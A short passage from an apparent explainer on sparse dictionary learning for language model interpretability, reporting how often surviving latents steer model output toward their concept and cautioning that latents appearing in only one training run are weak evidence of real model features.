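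The surviving latents were somewhat more useful for changing the model's behaviour. Adding a latent's direction to the activations moved the text towards the expected concept in 13.0 percent of trials, up from 6.3 percent. The comparison excludes latents without a valid description, which were much more common with the penalty.

If a model has more features than the dictionary has latents, two runs may find different selections of real features, so they can differ without either being wrong. But runs can also divide the same concept in different ways, in which case at least one division does not match the model's features. Every design discussed so far allows this, because more than one dictionary can give good reconstruction with few active latents. A latent that appears in only one run is therefore weak evidence that the model has a matching feature, even if the latent's label is clear.
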